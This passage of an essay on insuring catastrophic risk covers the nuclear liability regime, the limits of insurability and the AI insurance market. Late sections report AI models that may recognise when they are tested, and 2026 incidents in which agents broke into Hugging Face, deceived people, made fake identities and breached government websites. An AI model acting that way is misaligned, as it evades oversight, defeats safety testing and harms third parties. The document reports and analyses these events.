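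The disadvantage is that a supplier has less to lose from selling a defective part. The operator therefore has to demand better parts, which is reasonable to expect of a utility that chooses its own equipment and runs it for decades.

### The insurers and the industry's own inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that had 23 member companies in 2020, sells the liability policies. Its engineers regularly inspect plants and send operators their reports and recommendations (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). An operator that dislikes the advice cannot switch insurers, because the law requires the insurance and nobody else sells it. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the $500 million limit applies over the lifetime of the policy, so claims from one accident reduce what is left for the next.

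Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to the plant itself. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. NEIL is a mutual insurer that either keeps its profits or returns them to members through dividends and lower premiums, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview for people working on AI governance. Each member therefore gains when the others have fewer accidents.

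NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Trout illustrates INPO's power with a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 study of the institute. After a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

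### A stake in other operators' safety

The retrospective premiums give each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Suppose an accident caused $10 billion of harm to the public. The site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and operators would owe the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion, even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

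But the charge does not depend on how careful an operator has been. The company that caused the accident would pay the same $100 million per reactor as the others, and if it owned only one reactor, its competitors would pay almost 99 percent of the total. So the shared layer does little to make an operator careful at its own plant. It does give operators a reason to watch each other, but each would rather leave the work and expense to somebody else. INPO overcomes this problem by inspecting every operator on the industry's behalf.

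The incentive also stops growing at the liability limit. Operators would pay the same retrospective premiums for an accident that caused $200 billion of harm as for one that caused $16.3 billion.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The worst American accident happened in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers had $140 million available and began paying quickly. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom later returned what they had not spent, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action for economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003, by which time the insurers had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses.

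The system compensated victims well, but the accident did not test its provision for catastrophes. The operators paid no retrospective premiums, and no accident since has cost the public more than the private insurance covered.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for claims and litigation. The owner of a nuclear plant therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it doesn't care about its neighbours. An AI developer may have less to lose directly, since a model that helps someone cause a disaster could still work perfectly afterwards.

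In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to releases of radiation from three Japanese reactors. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, and says the Japanese government had to intervene financially. It calculates that the American system would provide up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident, a little over half of those damages, if operators paid a separate set of charges for each of the three reactors. If they paid only one set, the system would provide $16.3 billion, less than a fifth of the damages. Arceneaux and colleagues put the disaster's damages at more than $200 billion.

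### Did insurance make reactors safer?

Trout regards the nuclear system as a success. He reports that the insurers study how accidents could happen and that commentators have found INPO very effective. The insurers have also stayed in the market when others withdrew. In the mid-1980s many American businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price, but nuclear operators still could, and after the attacks of September 2001 the pool raised its limit from $200 million to $300 million. (This account comes from a chapter to which American Nuclear Insurers contributed much of the text.)

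This history shows that insurers can keep covering a catastrophic risk and inspect it closely, but it does not show how many accidents they prevented. The safety record does not show this either. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 0.05 probability of a core-damaging accident over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. At that rate, the chance of no such accident in the 47 years since Three Mile Island would be about 79 percent. If the reactors were twice as dangerous, it would still be about 62 percent.

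Public regulation was also changing during this period. The NRC licensed every plant, tightened security after 2001 and required further safety measures after Fukushima. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and the industry's dependence on public trust. INPO sent its warning about the negligent managers to the NRC as well as to the utility's board. Insurance probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because every operator had both an insurer and a regulator and there are no uninsured American plants for comparison.

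Critics of the Act object mainly to the liability limit. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that Congress introduced it as a ten-year measure to help a new industry. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that in 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act by only ten more years, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new kinds of reactor. In 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

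The limit is a subsidy in the sense that operators do not pay for the worst harm they might cause. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a very large accident, and the Congressional Research Service describes the dispute without giving a figure. With 0.005 core-damage accidents a year, if one in ten caused $200 billion of harm, the expected loss above the industry's $16 billion would be about $92 million a year. That is roughly $1 million per reactor, close to the premium for a single-reactor site. But the one in ten is a guess, and if the true figure were one in a hundred, the subsidy would be a tenth as large.

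Whether the Act subsidizes operators also depends on what it is compared with. It is clearly a subsidy compared with a rule that made operators pay for all harm. Under ordinary liability law, though, a utility that caused a $200 billion accident would go bankrupt, and its victims would share its remaining assets and whatever insurance it had chosen to buy. The Act makes other operators contribute $15 billion that they would not otherwise owe. Victims of a large accident might therefore receive more from the industry under the Act than without it, even though the Act limits what the industry must pay.

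The original federal promise to pay claims above a plant's private insurance still applies to small reactors. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, the plant would stay out of the shared fund and need no more than $74 million of private insurance. The government would pay claims above that, up to $560 million in total. As a result, the newest designs can have the least private money available for claims, even though insurers have little experience with them.

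### How far the example applies to AI

Trout argues that Congress should treat frontier AI developers much as it treated reactor operators. His proposal covers "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and solely liable for the resulting harm, and the law would cap that liability and require insurance for it. In his view, the developers that succeed are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious firms hold back (a form of the winner's curse). A premium would make even an overconfident developer pay something for the risk in advance.

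Trout also responds to critics who doubt that insurers reduce harm. Competition discourages insurers from funding safety research or pressing advice on customers, but he expects little competition over catastrophic AI risk, because insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, as they did for reactors. He is more cautious in a later paper, where he concludes that a specialised insurer is unlikely to emerge without a carefully designed insurance requirement. He adds that the requirement should not let a developer rely on a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns. A captive would leave the risk with the firm that created it, and no outsider could refuse cover.

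Trout's case for a liability limit is less convincing. He thinks a limit far above $200 billion or so would not make developers more careful and would only make them do less. But doing less is sometimes the right response, and the developer in the earlier example would have stopped only if it had needed about $310 billion of cover.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes the Price-Anderson Act as its model, but applies it to uses such as medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles. The analogy is weaker for these products because they are likely to cause many ordinary accidents that insurers can learn from, whereas the Act was written for a kind of accident that had never happened.

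Schwarcz and Wolff's comparison with cyber insurance may fit frontier AI better than the nuclear one, because reactors change slowly. A nuclear insurer can inspect the same plant for forty years and recover a loss through decades of later premiums. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so last year's inspection may be a poor guide to this year's danger. It is also unclear which developers will still be paying premiums in ten years.

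The shared fund also depends on having many members. It can raise $15 billion from ninety-five reactors at $158 million each, but would need $3 billion each from five AI developers. The estimates of the 1950s were crude, but engineers could calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contained and how far it might spread. Insurers have no comparable way to put an upper limit on the harm from an AI model that can copy itself or help someone make a weapon.

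The United States also does not require AI developers to hold an equivalent of a reactor licence. In 1955, insurers wanted the government to set strict standards for reactors before they put up their $60 million. Trout likewise says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. If Congress copied the insurance requirement without the licensing, AI insurers would have to decide for themselves which systems were safe enough to run, a judgment that nuclear insurers have always been able to leave largely to the government.

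## Losses that insurers cannot cover

Insurers of American reactors have never agreed to cover the worst possible accident. They would probably offer less coverage for a newer technology, because a rare and enormous loss lacks most of the features that make insurance work.

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) explains the criteria and applies them to losses from hacking and computer failures. The last column of the table below gives the likely result for a catastrophic technology accident, such as the escape of an engineered virus.

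| Criterion | What insurers need | Catastrophic technology accident |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Independent losses with a predictable chance | Hardly any record to predict from, and one accident may hit many policyholders |
| Maximum possible loss | A loss the insurer can survive | Fails unless the policy has a limit |
| Average loss per event | A moderate amount | The rarest outcomes may account for most of the average |
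| Loss exposure | Enough losses each year to learn from | Fails, since decades may pass without one |
| Information | No excessive moral hazard, and no rush of the worst risks to buy | The developer knows far more than the insurer, though inspection helps |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs and suits the buyer's budget | Possible for a small policy, doubtful for a large one |
| Cover limits | A limit the buyer will accept | Passes too easily |
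| Public policy | Cover that agrees with society's values | Depends on whether the insurance makes developers careless |
| Legal restrictions | Laws that allow the cover | Usually passes for accidents |

A judgment-proof developer has no objection to a low cover limit, so it and its insurer can agree on a policy that suits them both and leaves the victims with most of the loss.

Some AI risks can be insured. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) applies the same criteria to software that diagnoses patients. It concludes that the risk meets the criteria for independence, loss exposure and cover limits, and that the size of losses is acceptable if the product meets a quality requirement. Such software makes many small, mostly unrelated mistakes. A catastrophe may instead cost more than insurers have, affect many policyholders at once, have a probability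 that nobody can estimate, or leave nobody to make or pay a claim.

### Losses larger than insurers' capital

An insurer has to be able to pay a claim in the year it arrives, even after collecting only a few months of premiums. The money comes from its own capital and from reinsurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, brokers and AI companies, estimates that a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private capacity and that anything larger would be all but uninsurable. In the earlier example, the developer took its precaution only once the required cover reached about $70 billion, more than insurers could comfortably sell today.

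The earlier example left out the cost of capital. Suppose an insurer sells the developer a $100 billion policy against a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected claims are $100 million a year, but it needs access to $100 billion at all times. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $5 billion a year, or fifty times the expected claims. The annual premium rises to $5.1 billion, about half of what the developer owns.

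The insurer can reduce each customer's share of the cost of capital by using the same capital to back other policies. If it covered a hundred unrelated catastrophes, each as rare as this one, each customer would contribute $50 million to that cost, and the chance of two catastrophes in one year would be about half a percent. But it would first have to find ninety-nine more customers with unrelated $100 billion risks.

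Insurers often measure their exposure by a probable maximum loss, such as the loss they expect to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. The developer's 1 in 1,000 catastrophe is rarer than that, so the policy's probable maximum loss is zero. World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability* reports that after the attacks of September 2001, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, warned insurers to consider the possible maximum loss as well.

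In *Towards an Economic Theory of the Limits of Insurability*, Gollier (2001) doubts that size alone explains why insurers refuse large risks. He points out that a $100 billion earthquake in San Francisco would cost each American only $400 if everybody shared it equally. By the same arithmetic, $1 trillion of harm would cost each person in the world about $125. Enough money exists to cover such losses, but that leaves open why insurers cannot raise it.

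Gollier gives several reasons why insurers cannot cover some losses. Each company in a chain of reinsurers adds its own costs. Shareholders charge extra for a risk too large for them to diversify. An insurer that holds a huge reserve for a rare disaster may become inefficient because its managers no longer fear for their jobs. The reserve may also attract a takeover by someone who wants the cash. These obstacles are serious, but they come from how insurance companies are organised, and a government could change some of them.

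A very large claim also harms the insurer's other customers, because it leaves less capital to support their policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it started a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

### Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Most real risks fall somewhere between the independent accidents of the 100 car owners and the case where they all crashed in the same years. Suppose that every pair of policies in a pool of n has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always coincide. If σ is the standard deviation for one policy, the standard deviation of the average loss is

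σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

As the pool grows, the first term under the root shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. For one car owner, σ was 326 percent of the expected loss. A pool of 100 owners reduces this to 33 percent if their losses are independent, but only to 107 percent if ρ is 0.1. At that correlation, it would still be 103 percent with a million owners. Even a weak correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of selling more policies.

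AI creates this kind of correlation because many businesses rely on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with what insurers publicly say they cover, and describes this correlation as the clearest case of a new insurance problem. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that harmed many customers at once.

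Cyber insurance gives some grounds for optimism. Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses from 1971 to 2009 and found that only about 17 percent were connected to a loss at another firm, though records of past losses cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet. Trout reports that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, cost insurers about $3 billion. The industry's cyber claims that year still came to only 32 percent of premiums, below the usual target of 40 to 60 percent, but insurers had protected themselves with exclusions and low coverage limits for catastrophic scenarios.

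For an insurer that covers only frontier developers, having so few customers is a bigger problem than the correlation between their accidents. With five customers, it could not rely on the law of large numbers even if the accidents were independent.

### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

An insurer asked for $100 billion of cover might put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Its expected claims would then be between $10 million and $1 billion a year. Biener and colleagues find that insurers with scarce data set high deductibles and low limits, and that rapid technical change can make even good data misleading.

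Uncertainty doesn't always prevent a sale. Gollier imagines a new driver who puts his chance of an accident at 15 percent, while the insurer puts it at 20 percent. The driver thinks the policy is overpriced and may go without it. If the estimates were reversed, he would be keen to buy. On average such disagreements should cancel out, unless the insurer dislikes unknown odds more than its customer does, or the customer is overconfident. Overconfidence may well be a problem in AI, where Trout expects the developers who succeed to be those who most underestimate the danger.

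Nuclear insurers set their prices with almost no accidents to learn from, and they seem to have done it rather well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 study compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers' was closer, though this was a kind of accident that they knew to expect.

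Insurers did much worse with the pandemic of 2020, when governments closed businesses of every kind for months. Business-interruption insurance pays a firm for income it loses when it cannot trade, typically because of a fire or a flood. According to Trout, insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and the supply problems that followed. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but the wording was unclear and courts ruled against them.

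Cyber insurance claims also rose unexpectedly, as criminals exploited frightened people and staff who had suddenly started working from home on insecure systems. Life insurers had the most obvious reason to fear a pandemic, but they came through fairly well. They had studied past epidemics, and European rules already required them to hold capital against a pandemic.

Trout explains the difference by distinguishing known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a danger that insurers recognise but cannot measure precisely, such as a reactor meltdown or, for a life insurer, a pandemic. He finds that insurers price these competently. An unknown unknown is a danger they have not considered, such as the effect of a pandemic on cyber claims, or an attack on the scale of September 2001. He thinks insurers fail ruinously with these, though no worse than governments and other businesses.

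The distinction is useful but oversimplifies the problem. Property insurers knew that pandemics happen, but they missed how a virus could lead to a restaurant's insurance claim through a government order to close. Similarly, an insurer might think carefully about AI-designed viruses and still be surprised by which of its policies had to pay for one. Trout's successful cases also come from policies with limits and exclusions, so they show that insurers can price the part of a catastrophe they have agreed to cover, but not whether they could price all of it.

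### Heavy tails and policy limits

Losses have a heavy tail when extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. In Biener and colleagues' data, the median cyber loss was $1.9 million, but the average was $40.5 million. The largest case, in which criminals laundered $13.3 billion through a branch of the Bank of China, made up a third of the total. An insurer that had studied only the other 993 cases would have put the average at $27 million.

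The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of such losses. If m is the smallest possible loss and a is the exponent, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The average loss is am/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1 and infinite when a is 1 or less.

The average loss can be infinite, as it is when m = $1 billion and a = 1. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the average. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so they add another $2.3 billion. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

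A policy limit stops this. If the insurer pays the loss or the limit C, whichever is smaller, its expected payout for each accident is

m + ∫ (m/x)^a dx, taken from m to C

This works out at m(1 + ln(C/m)) when a = 1 and m(2√(C/m) − 1) when a = 0.5. With m at $1 billion, the amounts are:

| Exponent a | Average loss | Expected payout, limit of $100bn | Limit of $1,000bn | Limit of $10,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
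| 2 | $2bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| 1 | Infinite | $5.6bn | $7.9bn | $10.2bn |
| 0.5 | Infinite | $19bn | $62bn | $199bn |

If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the insurer's expected yearly claims are a thousandth of these figures, or $5.6 million for a $100 billion limit and an exponent of 1. An insurer can therefore price a policy even when the average loss is infinite, because the policy does not cover losses beyond its limit.

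The limit also reduces the insurer's error when it misjudges how likely extreme losses are. If the insurer believes that the exponent is 1 when it is really 0.5, it underestimates its claims by a factor of about 3.4 with a limit of $100 billion, and by a factor of almost 20 with a limit of $10 trillion. Insurers therefore have good reason to prefer small limits when they know little about the worst losses, even though that is when victims most need large ones.

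The dollar damage from an accident is always finite, because an accident cannot destroy more than exists. Suppose the most it could destroy is worth $1,000,000 billion. The expected harm would then be about $15 billion with an exponent of 1 and about $2,000 billion with an exponent of 0.5. A $100 billion policy would cover 38 percent of the expected harm with the first exponent and 1 percent with the second. Even if the insurer calculated its premium perfectly, the developer in the second case would pay for only 1 percent of the expected harm.

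Pooling does not help with tails this heavy, even if the losses are independent. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the typical loss per policy in a pool of 100 is dozens of times greater than the typical loss on a single policy, because a large pool is much more likely to include an enormous loss.

Another argument for leaving a customer with part of a large loss does not depend on the insurer's finances. Zeckhauser (1996), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, concludes that when customers' own efforts do most to prevent catastrophes, even an insurer with infinite resources should keep them at some risk if losses are high. But bearing part of the loss gives no extra incentive to a judgment-proof developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

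### The dismal theorem

The calculation so far ignores that a dollar is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. Accounting for this can make the expected harm infinite, even if nobody can lose more than they own. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) develops this idea into what Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

In a simplified version, a catastrophe leaves people with a fraction c of their normal consumption. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is then worth 1/c^η times as much as usual, where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when consumption falls to a hundredth. Suppose the probability of ending up below c is c^k, so a larger k makes the worst outcomes less likely. The expected value of an extra dollar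 is then k/(k − η) times its usual value if k is greater than η. With η still at 2, the expected value is three times the usual value when k is 3, but it is infinite when k is 2 or less, and people would give up almost anything today to have a little more after the catastrophe.

In the full theorem, Weitzman derives the heavy tail from people's limited evidence about how the climate and the economy behave. Since they cannot be sure how widely outcomes vary, they have to allow a greater chance of extreme ones than any single bell curve would give. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to give a finite answer. An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor, but the answer then depends mainly on where the floor is.

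William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concludes that the theorem needs special conditions that do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of a dollar must rise fast enough as people approach ruin. In the simplified version, raising k from 2 to 3 is enough to remove the infinity and make ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits possible again. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

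Nordhaus's argument against treating ruin as an infinite loss is the stronger one. If a tiny chance of ruin outweighed everything else, society would have to spend all its income on preventing it and could not choose between two such dangers. A ban might also carry a small risk of ruin, for example if it prevented people from inventing a defence against some other disaster. The expected losses with and without the ban would then both be infinite, and comparing them would give no reason to prefer either policy.

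However, a finite expected value is of little use to an insurer or a regulator if nobody can estimate it. With η at 2, the expected value of an extra dollar is 3 if k is 3 and 21 if k is 2.1. Nobody could use records of past accidents to tell those two cases apart, because the difference lies in outcomes that nobody has observed. No finite premium reflects the full harm of a technology if Weitzman is right about it. If Nordhaus is right, such a premium exists but depends heavily on somebody's judgment about the tail.

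### How a risk becomes insurable

Gollier objects to treating criteria like Berliner's as a fixed boundary. He calls a risk uninsurable only if no deal could benefit both buyer and seller in present circumstances. Lloyd's of London once insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, and ordinary insurers covered the European rocket Ariane V before it had a track record. Divorce is common enough to provide plenty of data, but nobody can buy insurance against it because a couple with a generous policy would have less reason to stay together. Insurers' willingness to cover a risk depends on the price, the information they can get and how much risk they want to take on, all of which can change.

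Insurers' ability to cover cyber risk has changed. Biener and colleagues found serious problems with correlated losses, missing data and hidden information at a time when about 6 percent of American companies had cyber insurance. Trout reports that cyber insurance has since been profitable in most years.

Decades of experience have made nuclear reactor insurers confident enough to keep more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers. But Trout finds that since 1957 they have not substantially increased the maximum cover they offer, after adjusting for inflation.

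Better information can make a risk uninsurable. Gollier gives the example of genetic tests. Once an insurer knows that a customer will fall ill, there is no risk left to share, and the premium approaches the cost of the illness. Similarly, if a safety test showed that an AI model could easily help somebody start a pandemic, an insurer that saw the result would refuse to cover the model or charge a prohibitive price. That would be a good outcome if the developer then kept the model off the market, but it would not make more insurance available.

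Trout and colleagues are optimistic about ordinary AI risks, but they think society-wide disasters, such as those caused by AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control over AI systems, will require new institutions, possibly including government backstops.

### Losses that leave nobody to claim or pay

No price or information could make human extinction insurable. Insurance works by moving money from people who have escaped a loss to people who have not. In the ideal market that Gollier describes, where everybody shares risks fully, each person's final wealth depends only on how much wealth there is in total. Insurance can therefore only spread a loss. If an accident destroyed half the world's wealth, insurers could affect who bore the loss, but the survivors would still be poorer by half. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

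In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) describes extinction as an extreme judgment-proof problem, since nobody would be left to hold the developer or its insurer to account. He adds that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. A government backstop can help with a loss of $1 trillion because a state can borrow and tax for decades, but extinction would leave no taxpayers.

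The possibility of extinction also distorts insurers' incentives. An insurer that sold a $100 billion policy would pay claims only if people survived the disaster. If it set premiums purely by expected claims, it would charge nothing for the risk of extinction and give no discount for a precaution that prevented only extinction. Many precautions would reduce the risk of both kinds of disaster. For example, a model that refuses to help design viruses is less likely to contribute to either a small outbreak or a pandemic that kills everyone. But a developer that had to choose which to prevent would get a lower premium for preventing the smaller disaster.

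Gollier notes that future generations cannot buy insurance because they do not exist yet. They could not sue after an extinction either, since they would never exist. The developer would have to pay any charge for that risk in advance, and someone other than an insurer would have to set the amount.

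## Insurance for AI developers: the market and the proposed requirements

Nobody can insure against extinction, and the largest AI developers cannot fully insure against much smaller disasters either. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these developers are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of liability cover, but cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His comment appears in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times in October 2026. A government that required such cover would therefore have to ensure that someone sold it.

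### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Insurers wrote most of the policies that now cover AI without considering AI. An ordinary business policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes harm from an AI system, so a customer may have cover that the insurer never charged for. The industry calls this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of insured AI risk. Customers cannot count on it, because a general liability policy pays for accidents, or "occurrences", and the National Law Review warns that insurers may deny that harm from an AI system is one.

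Insurers began trying to remove this silent cover in late 2025. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The newsletter aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text or images).

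| Verisk form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products the firm has sold or work it has completed |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing The Information, reports that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI damage by April. Many insurers want the option to exclude AI damage, but these figures do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no immediate plans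 to use its exclusions.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in practice, and that they regulate by withdrawing coverage, because many American businesses cannot do anything they cannot insure. That may be true of a small firm that wants to use a chatbot, but it is much less true of a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can train a model without insurance for the harm it might cause. If an insurer refuses to cover that harm, the training continues, and the developer and its possible victims bear the loss.

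Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both have links to the Lloyd's of London market. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the latter. Underwriters often run simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes, so even a small policy gives regulators and investors some evidence that an outsider has examined the system.

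According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Developers cannot fully explain how any frontier model reaches its answers, so a policy with that exclusion might be worth very little to them.

Insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but at least one developer has already faced a large liability. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated copies of their books, and Semafor reports that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. The settlement is thirty times Munich Re's limit, even though the case involved no physical injury.

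Developers could also insure themselves through captives, as Microsoft, Meta and Google have done for cyber and social media liabilities. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI had discussed setting one up but said it did not have one.

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer limits in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if they pool their incident records, agree on testing standards and study how one fault could lead to many claims. Several contributors to the report work for companies that sell or broker insurance. For now, however, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a fault in an AI provider's underlying model. This would protect insurers from thousands of simultaneous claims but leave their customers without cover when a frontier developer's mistake spreads most widely.

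### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its stock-market filing public in late October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also says it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

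The warning agrees with what insurers say about the market, but it is not a forecast, because companies preparing to sell shares usually disclose many risks. It identifies two separate obstacles, limited insurance capacity and the difficulty of estimating how likely the incident is. Investors could add capacity by putting more money at risk, but that would not help insurers estimate the likelihood.

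Anthropic says its models may recognise when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An insurer that relies on tests might therefore give a discount for a model that behaves well only during the tests. Anthropic also says models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that may go unnoticed until after release.

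### Why the incidents of 2026 matter to underwriters

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In other incidents that year, AI models deceived people, created fake identities and broke into government websites during testing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but insurers now have to ask developers different questions because of them.

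An AI developer can create a large liability before it sells anything. Hugging Face, for example, suffered its loss because of a test inside another company. To set a premium, an insurer therefore needs to know how the developer contains models during training and testing, as well as how many customers use them and for what. Bloomberg Law observes that most assessments of AI risk still focus on intended uses that go wrong, and that few consider systems acting on their own.

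Insurers can also learn from the incidents. In the earlier example, a careful developer and a careless one would have almost the same record after twenty years because catastrophes are so rare. Containment failures are more common, so insurers can use them to tell the two developers apart sooner. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says that the Hugging Face attack exposed weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that would lead to the gravest disasters.

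Insurers can use such evidence only if they learn of it, and a developer that expects its premium to rise after an incident has a reason not to report it. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested connecting insurance to the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. An insurer could in some circumstances use a safety report made by staff under the agreement to deny the cover that protects executives from personal liability. This might make executives take such reports more seriously, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from making any.

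The frequency of cyberattacks may also be changing. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and a magazine article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries may need to revisit how often they expect large attacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to prevent misuse, but Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, points out that the restriction also keeps the model from the experts insurers rely on to evaluate it.

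Many underwriters may overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Two designs for an insurance requirement

Trout compares a badly designed requirement with a better one.

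| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small product accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failures, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
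| Captives | Allowed | Developers may not use their own |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad requirement. To win customers and gather claims data, each might charge too little at first and wait to see what losses occurred. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and the largest developers would insure through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout therefore expects developers to take very little extra care, even though the requirement would produce many policies.

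Under the narrow requirement, developers would struggle to find anyone to sell them the insurance. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent, and American nuclear insurance costs about 0.2 percent. An insurer charging 6 to 10 percent would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten to seventeen years. Trout thinks private insurers would probably not sell cover much above $500 million.

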